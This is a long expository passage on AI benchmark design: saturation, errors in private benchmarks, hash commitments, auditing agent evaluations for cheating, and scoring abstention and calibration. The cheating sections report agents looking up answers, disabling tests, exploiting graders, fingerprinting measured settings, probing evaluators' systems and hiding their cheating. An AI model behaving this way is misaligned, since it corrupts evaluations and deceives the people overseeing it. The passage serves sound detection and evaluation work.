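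The index also depends heavily on the study's use of the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 1,000 questions, had an index of 0.77, which is "high" saturation. With the full number of questions, its index would be below 0.001, which is "very low". When the researchers made this change across the study, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar.

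Even a much larger study of this kind could not show that secrecy is useless, because real progress also causes saturation. Five models might each score about 98% on a secret algebra exam because they have all learned school algebra thoroughly, or because the exam leaked and they memorised it. To test whether secrecy works, researchers would need to compare how far gains on public and private questions carry over to fresh questions.

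LiveBench shows that scores can also cluster well below the maximum. Its leading models scored about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as a sign that progress had stagnated, not that the models had completed the task. Because the organisers keep replacing the questions, memorisation is unlikely to explain these scores. The models may have been about equally capable, or the test may have been too small to separate them.

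The study provides even less evidence about generated questions. It found no significant difference in saturation between 14 templated benchmarks and 46 others. But "templated" here means the questions follow a repeated pattern, whether or not the organiser generates new ones for each test.

Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in benchmarks with more questions. Part of this comes from how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. They also found less saturation in expert-written benchmarks than in others of a similar age, which seems a more useful hint for designers.

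### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

A private benchmark can contain many errors, even when experts have vetted it. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review by Epoch, which runs the benchmark, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the share of problems with errors as 42%.

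The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of what must have been 350. If every error had caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored 58%. Some errors probably did less harm, but outsiders had no way to check.

Public benchmarks contain serious errors too, but outsiders can check for them. OpenAI, which didn't create SWE-bench Pro, examined its public tasks and judged about 30% of them to be broken. With FrontierMath, people without access to the problems had to wait for Epoch to check them.

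Hidden questions can also favour some models over others. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the organiser keeps only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. They criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, for a milder version of this. Its organisers kept questions that five models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. Readers can allow for this only if the organiser says how it chose the questions.

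Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose keeping a benchmark's content private but making its design public. By content they mean the questions, the answer key and the rules for turning answers into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, together with the evidence that it does so. They compare five cases:

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Private while in use | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades |
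| NIST face recognition test | Private | Partly public, with published protocols and detailed results |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Private | Mostly private beyond broad task categories |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers | New prompts from users, with a public ranking formula | Partly public |
| HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests | Public | Public |

They find that none of the five fully meets their ideal. Scale AI raises a particular concern because it also sells training data, which may resemble its tests. Chatbot Arena's constantly changing prompts did not prevent selective reporting. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest.

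The case for hiding content also draws on economic theory. In one model that Truong and colleagues describe, an organiser hides how much weight each part of a test carries, so a developer has to improve on several parts instead of concentrating on one. This can work better than any scheme that discloses the weights if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the organiser does. It is less clear whether real AI companies fit those assumptions.

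A public design would help someone notice that a "general intelligence" test consists mainly of programming. It would not have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, because those were in the content. Catching such errors requires someone other than the organiser to see at least some of the questions.

### Committing to questions before revealing them

A commitment scheme lets an organiser fix a set of questions now and prove later that it hasn't changed them. The organiser runs the file of questions through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a hash, and publishes the hash. Changing even one letter would almost certainly change the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. When the organiser releases the file, anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

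The hash reveals almost nothing about a long, unpredictable file. But someone who can guess the exact wording of a short question can hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. The organiser can prevent this by adding a long random string to each question before hashing it and keeping the string secret until release.

Morla and colleagues publish the size of AgentFairBench's private set, its mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the rules for constructing its items, a hash of each item and a hash of the whole file. They say this lets a third party confirm, without seeing any items, that the set existed before any model was scored, has the stated composition and has not been swapped.

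Before the secret items are released, an outsider can count their published hashes and check that the list hasn't changed, but can't tell whether an item is about lending or medicine, or whether the organiser really used the listed items to score a model. Publishing the hashes is useful because it makes a false statement detectable once someone sees the underlying file, but it is not yet an audit.

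A hash also cannot show that the questions are good, as Morla and colleagues acknowledge. They asked one practitioner in each field to review the profiles, and the reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 difficulty labels. Triage only decides who is seen first, so the clinician rejected three labels that treated low-priority patients as refusals, an objection that no outsider could have raised from the hashes alone.

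AgentFairBench's leaderboard labels each score by how it was checked. For a "verified" score, the maintainers ran the model on the private items themselves. For a "trace-only" score, they recalculated the result from the submitter's records. A "self-reported" score has had neither check. Every score in the paper, including those of Morla and colleagues, is self-reported, so none has yet been checked on the private items.

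Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system that combines commitments with sample disclosure and delayed release. Independent testers put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. Each round lasts about a month.

1. A tester writes questions and a scoring method, and publishes hashes of them before testing any model.
2. The tester runs the models and publishes hashes of their answers.
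3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions, and the tester reveals them with the models' answers.
4. Other testers check the revealed material against the hashes and rerun the questions. A large mismatch leads to an investigation.
5. At the end of the round, the tester publishes everything and retires the questions.

The first step stops a tester from dropping questions after seeing which models fail them. Random selection matters because a tester who chose the sample could reveal only the best questions. The hashes don't stop a tester from secretly giving the questions to a favoured developer. Wohnig and colleagues expect other testers' scores to expose this. Those scores should reveal a large advantage but may miss a small one.

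Even a small sample can reveal that many hidden questions are wrong. If 10% of 500 hidden questions are wrong, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, it will do so less than half the time. The sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since three bad questions out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. Questions that are made public also can't be used in future tests.

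A random public–private split, like the one in MCP-Atlas, gives outsiders a much larger sample to inspect without revealing any more of the private questions. They can check the whole public half, and the share of bad questions there is a good estimate of the share in the private half. The estimate becomes unreliable if the organiser later corrects only one half.

Delayed release eventually lets anyone inspect every question, but by then people may have relied on the scores for months. PeerBench's monthly rounds keep that delay short but require a constant supply of new questions. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype, but they leave open how to combine scores from different testers fairly and how to reuse good questions. They do not report testing whether the system catches cheating.

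## How are tests of AI agents audited for cheating?

Auditors check for cheating by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, ran and looked up. They also try to close loopholes before the test starts, because an agent can sometimes find the answers during the test even if the questions were kept out of its training data. Reviewers still miss some cheating, and agents still find loopholes that the designers overlooked.

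An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. This gives it three ways to cheat that a model answering exam questions mostly lacks. It can look up a published solution during the test, such as a contestant's write-up of an old hacking puzzle, even if the solution appeared after the model's training ended. It can read files that the designers left in the test environment, such as a project history that includes the fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. It can also exploit the grader, for example by deleting the check that a bug triggers instead of fixing the bug.

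### What CAISI found in its own logs

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published the results of a search through the center's old test logs. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people checked each case of successful cheating.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
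| SWE-bench Verified | Found a newer version of the code, with the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server by overloading it instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. They are also averages over many models, most of which never cheated successfully. CAISI traced all five cases of grader exploitation on SWE-bench Verified to one model, o4-mini, which attempted each of 498 tasks once. Exploiting the grader therefore added up to one percentage point to o4-mini's score and, as far as CAISI could tell, nothing to the scores of the other four models. Both cases of looking up newer code came from another model, o3. The CVE-Bench rate probably reflects the tasks more than the models, because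 it covers only 15 tasks and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this did not raise their scores because the scoring system restores the tests before grading.

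Newer models also try to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked did so on some of AISI's hacking tasks. A setup mistake made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

Auditors have to look at what the agent did, because asking it afterwards doesn't work well. The models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning.

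### Reviewing transcripts

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, and spot checks easily miss rare behavior. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having AI models flag suspicious runs for people to check. CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as any use of internet search, and narrowed the criteria as people checked the results. The reviewers became more accurate when given the intended solution, the agent's pass or fail result, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models and has used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

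The number of transcripts an auditor needs depends on how rare the cheating is. If a share v of transcripts contains a violation and the reviewer catches a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − v × s)ⁿ

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that ruling out a violation rate of 5% or more takes about 75 clean transcripts if human reviewers catch 80% of violations, or about 120 if an AI scanner catches half. These numbers match the formula with a 5% chance of finding nothing by luck. To rule out a rate of 0.2%, like that of grader exploitation in CAISI's SWE-bench logs, even a perfect reviewer would need about 1,500 clean transcripts. A clean sample of 120 can therefore show that cheating isn't common, but it is weak evidence that cheating never happens.

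Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw: access to answers, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. In five widely used benchmarks, the scanners found confirmed problems, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed. But the scanners missed other problems, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The human graders could see the scanners' output when they labeled the final test set, so the measured agreement between graders and scanners may be too high.

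### Closing loopholes and stating rules

Many of CAISI's recommended fixes are simple. Designers can cut off internet access, delete project histories and leftover solution files, and stop agents from editing anything that affects the score. They can also add hidden tests to catch code written to pass only the visible ones.

Agents mostly used the internet for legitimate purposes such as installing software, and cutting off access blocks those uses too. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but in its hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites.

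Developers can repair leaky benchmarks themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, reports that all four agent benchmarks the company used leaked solutions through project histories or web search. Poolside removed the histories, sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and reviewed its own runs with an AI judge and by hand. It found no significant cheating, although nobody outside the company seems to have checked.

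A badly written rule can make honest work look like cheating. CAISI originally instructed agents on CVE-Bench to use only the material provided, but it thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as human security researchers often do. Under the new rules, agents may do that, but they may not look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. They fail if they cause the required effect in any way other than by exploiting the flaw. The clearer wording led to fewer false alarms from the AI reviewers. CAISI adds that evaluators have to enforce such rules, since otherwise a model can score higher by ignoring them.

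Evaluators may also run the same benchmark under different conditions without realizing it. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators did not. It learned of the difference from their published transcripts because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting.

For benchmarks with secret questions, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and withholding the rest. Outsiders can then check how the organizer ran the test and handled suspected cheating. Public logs have already allowed such checks on SWE-bench. After users discovered that agents could find fixes in the project history, they went back through the logs of submissions to see which leaderboard results this had affected.

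### An audit of an agent leaderboard

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks. They wanted to distinguish problems that could have occurred from those that did.

The audit began with a provenance review. For each benchmark, two researchers assessed whether solutions could have been in the training data, whether the agent could look them up during the test, and whether the test software leaked answers or other hidden material. They rated each of these three routes open, partly open, closed or unknown, and rated a route closed only if the evidence was complete.

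None of the 27 ratings was "closed". A route with missing records can never be rated closed, so this does not show that every route could be used to cheat. Lookup was open on seven benchmarks and partly open on the other two, but Yang and colleagues confirmed no case of it. They confirmed actual incidents on only four benchmarks (AssistantBench, SciCode, TAU-bench Airline and an older version of USACO), and in all four the test software was at fault. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers agreed about incidents on only four of the nine benchmarks, so this part of the review depends heavily on interpretation.

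Yang and colleagues took 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran two web searches for each, one for the task's ID and one for a distinctive phrase. Of the 40 searches, 35 returned a page about the task in the top ten results. Seven led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. An agent with web search could therefore often find help, but the searches don't show that any agent did.

The third stage tested the models' memory without giving them any tools. Models in the 2025 file-naming experiment did better on SWE-bench than on outside tasks, but the outside tasks may have been harder. Yang and colleagues therefore matched 199 SWE-bench tasks with similar bug fixes from the same projects. They dropped 98 pairs because at least one bug report named the file, and one more because both tasks concerned the same bug.

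| Model | Right file among three guesses, benchmark | Matched tasks | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 points (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 points (−7 to 21) |

Neither gap is clearly different from zero. The experiment had too few pairs to tell whether a gap exists, since an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap would take roughly 350. The matched tasks were also public, so the models may have memorized some of them, which would make the gap smaller.

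Finally, Yang and colleagues checked a scoring program meant to detect when a model reproduced the accepted fix. The program flagged 3 of 168 answers. Two of the researchers reviewed 83 of the answers and agreed that five were reproductions, only one of which the program had flagged. Its other two flags were false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how often models recite fixes, which seems right.

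### Fingerprinting without intent

An agent can exploit a benchmark without being asked to cheat or showing any sign of trying to. In Gallego's automated search for faster graphics-chip programs, for example, 16 of 53 improvements failed to carry over to a held-out setting.

Gallego traced nine of the 16 failures to fingerprinting, or tuning a program to features that identify the measured settings, such as a particular problem size. Two other programs gave wrong results outside the measured settings, and three used strategies that suited only the measured data or sizes. The remaining two had reached the hardware's limit.

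In one task, a rule against fingerprinting didn't prevent it. The task description forbade writing a setting's value into the program in advance, but the winning program read the value while running and then switched to a fast path made for that value. This defeated the rule's purpose without violating its wording.

Searching the code for such switches is easy and catches many cases, but not all. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine, which doubled the program's speed in the measured settings but cut it to a third of the starting speed in the held-out one. The new code contained no switch, so only running it in another setting revealed the problem. That test has to measure speed as well as correctness, because eight of the nine fingerprinted programs gave correct results in the held-out setting but ran slower than the starting program.

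The held-out setting must be hard to guess. Gallego caught two programs because the held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, are not powers of two, and the models had prepared fast paths for powers of two.

### Cheating, permitted tool use or an unclear rule?

CAISI's *Background* to its guidance argues that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, determines whether a solution spoils the measurement. AISI instead asks whether an action was out of scope or against the rules. Auditors should keep these questions separate because, as Gallego's fingerprinted programs show, a score can be misleading even if the agent broke no explicit rule.

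Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a procedure called HackDetect for deciding whether a score is misleading:

1. Did the test make available some information or control that the agent wasn't supposed to need?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Did the grader give credit for the result?

Cheating inflates an agent's score only if the agent opens something it shouldn't, uses it in its submission, and gets credit as a result. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but the file doesn't affect its submission, the score is still valid. If it copies the answers but gets no credit, it has behaved badly without inflating its score.

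When a comparison is possible, Shao and colleagues subtract the agent's score without the shortcut from its score with it. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 means the agent got full marks with the shortcut and zero without it. These differences come only from cases with a suitable comparison, so they don't show how much typical scores are inflated.

Across 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, the highest shortcut rates that Shao and colleagues highlight are 67.0% of transcripts on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. These are far above CAISI's rates, partly because HackDetect counts more behaviors as shortcuts. In one AutoLab task, the instructions mentioned a publicly documented best solution to a sorting problem, and the agent submitted it. HackDetect counts this as misleading because the agent did no search of its own. The score is poor evidence that the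 agent can discover new solutions, but I would blame the task rather than the agent, because an engineer given the same task would sensibly use the published solution.

Tool use is acceptable if the rules allow it and the agent still does the intended work, as when it reads a programming language's documentation. It is cheating if the agent breaks a clear rule or gets credit without doing the intended work. Some cases, such as downloading source code under CAISI's old CVE-Bench instructions, depend on an unclear rule. The fair response is to clarify the rule and rerun every model. If that costs too much, the evaluator can publish the score under both readings of the rule.

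### Reporting the score

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a test's result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours. The interval around that estimate was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

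An agent's score depends on how auditors count the tasks it passed by cheating. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by cheating. Counting those 10 as failures gives 60%, which is too low if the agent could have solved some of them honestly. Excluding them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%, which is too high if the agent cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. Rerunning the 10 tasks with the loophole closed is better than either because it measures what the agent can do without the shortcut.

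Anthropic used two of these methods on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. Because the benchmark tests search, looking things up is a problem only when it turns up leaked answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detector flagged 11 answers from a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

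Anthropic's changelog lists the old score, the new score, the number of flagged answers and what Anthropic did with them. An evaluator should publish at least this, plus the rules the agent received, its internet access and how reviewers looked for cheating. An evaluator that can't close the loophole and rerun the test should report two scores, one counting the flagged runs as failures and one counting them as successes.

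## How can a benchmark reward honest confidence?

A benchmark can reward honest confidence by giving partial credit when a model abstains, for example by replying "I don't know", so that guessing scores better than abstaining only when the model is likely to be right. It can also ask for a probability with each answer and score that number. Most popular benchmarks do neither. Partial credit shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below a threshold the organiser sets. Scores for stated probabilities show more, but they are easy to misread because they also depend on how much the model knows.

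### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention and sometimes scores higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. Guessing September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing.

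SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, but developers often quote only the accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors.

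Kalai and colleagues also surveyed ten evaluations behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which AI judges score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, judges give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a hallucination. Ten is a small sample, but these were among the benchmarks developers quoted when releasing models.

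### Setting a price for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Here t is the confidence threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering is worthwhile. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.60 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining, so it should abstain. If it were 80% likely to be right, it should answer.

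An error penalty creates the same incentive. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, where

L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly lists it as 2.) With this penalty, the model that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. The two scales always rank models in the same order, because subtracting t from the first score and dividing by 1 − t gives the second.

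| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

The idea is much older than language models. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and gives a general formula for any three rewards:

t = (abstention − error) / (correct − error)

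For example, an exam that gives 4 marks for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for an error has a confidence threshold of 1/5, above which answering raises the expected score. If each question has four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so guessing still scores better on average than leaving a blank.

### Telling the model the rule

No single confidence threshold suits every use, because inventing an elevator's weight limit does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If a benchmark penalises errors without a stated penalty, a model can lose points because its developer assumed a different one.

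Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are questions whose prompts state how correct answers, errors and abstentions are scored. A prompt might explain that an abstention earns 75% credit, or that an error costs three points. Whatever confidence threshold the prompt sets, a model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. They call this behavioral calibration, and an auditor can look for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of correct answers and errors. Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to benchmarks that developers already use, because a few separate hallucination tests do little to offset the many that reward guessing.

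An open rubric can also include an instruction to make a best guess. When both OpenAI models were given one, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy under the usual prompt came from declining to guess, not from having less knowledge.

### The SimpleQA case study

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used a simple consistency check on four models.

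1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The table gives each model's average score per question before and after adding the check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, prompt asks for best guess | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
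| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring rule was unstated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%. It also lowered accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

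The check works differently in the middle column. The prompt there forbids abstaining, so when the model's two answers disagree, it picks the better one instead of withholding both. The gain from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

The check also raised all four models' scores at L = 1 when the prompt didn't mention penalties, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro. The penalty removed the incentive to guess, and stating it let the models adjust, which had a large effect on some of them. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 at L = 1 when the prompt left out the rule and 0.22 when the prompt included it.

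At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them. A model scores below zero when the share of its attempted answers that are correct is less than t. The models were therefore right on less than 75% of the questions they attempted when the prompt set a 75% threshold, and less than 90% when it set 90%. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid a negative score.

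Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose expects it to realise that an error would be dangerous. An open rubric tests whether a model can act on a stated penalty, but not whether it can do the harder job of judging from the question how serious an error would be. A benchmark with unstated penalties could test this, but its organiser would have to decide how bad each kind of error is. Marking every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

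### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions because the firm removed those that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. The original prompt describes admitting ignorance as better than a wrong answer but doesn't specify how much better, so it is only partly an open rubric.

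A second AI model marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a). The benchmark's main result, now called the net score, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This is the penalty rule with L = 1, or a threshold of 50%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention. This can be very different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. If partial answers are left out, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong,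 compared with 58% of Haiku's. Haiku abstained far more often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable.

Different models lead on net score and hallucination rate in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It must therefore have been wrong on about 12% of questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A small model can do well on this measure because, as OpenAI explains, knowing less can make it easier to tell when to decline. For example, a model that knows no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. A low hallucination rate is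 good evidence that a model declines when it lacks the answer, but it doesn't measure how many answers the model knows.

When the hallucination rate is part of a larger score, a model can lose points by learning something. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's results. Its hallucination rate is 57%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right. If it learns the answer to one of the nine it abstained on, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12/20, or 60%. The index gains 0.10 points from the accuracy and loses 0.14 from the hallucination rate,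 so the model's overall score falls. The net score would rise from 67 to 68.

The net score has a weakness too: a model that always abstains gets zero, which would have ranked fourth of 36 models in 2025. The leader then, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. None of the models always abstained, and the top score is now far above zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty in a future version, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one in three.

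AA-Omniscience keeps most of its questions private. At the launch of version 1.1, the public and private scores of 86 models had a correlation of 0.991. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues chose public questions on which models' results matched those on the full set. If the firm did the same for version 1.1, this selection produced some of the agreement, and the correlation is weaker evidence against contamination than it would be after a random split.

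### Scoring a stated probability

A model that abstains at t = 0.75 might be 70% confident or 5% confident. To tell these apart, a benchmark can ask for the probability itself. The usual way to score it is the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of being correct, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose a model believes that it has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 90%, its expected score is 0.33, and if it claims certainty, 0.40. A score that is best on average when a model states what it believes is called a proper scoring rule.

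If we apply the threshold rule at every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting the model's answer only where p exceeds t, the average score is (1 + y)/2 minus half the Brier score. One stated probability can therefore replace a separate run at every threshold, provided the model would act on the probability it states.

Expected calibration error measures only how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are correct. The auditor sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If a model gets 40 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 5 points.

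A model can have zero calibration error and still not help anyone decide which of its answers to trust. For example, a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. The measured calibration error also depends on how the auditor divides the answers into confidence bands.

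ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used both measures on 15 models. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered all the questions three times.

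The table includes a comparison that isn't in the paper. A model with accuracy A that stated A as its confidence on every question would get a Brier score of A(1 − A). A lower score shows that the model's confidence was higher, on average, for its correct answers than for its incorrect ones.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
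| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. Its Brier score is no evidence for this, because it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The comparison with constant confidence does support the conclusion. Claude improves on it by about 0.08 and Gemini by 0.04, so Gemini's Brier score owes more to getting answers right and Claude's more to knowing which ones are right.

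They also report that five models did worse than a random guesser who always states 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875. That baseline is misleading because the guesser scores well only by failing so predictably. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than if it had always stated its own accuracy as its confidence.

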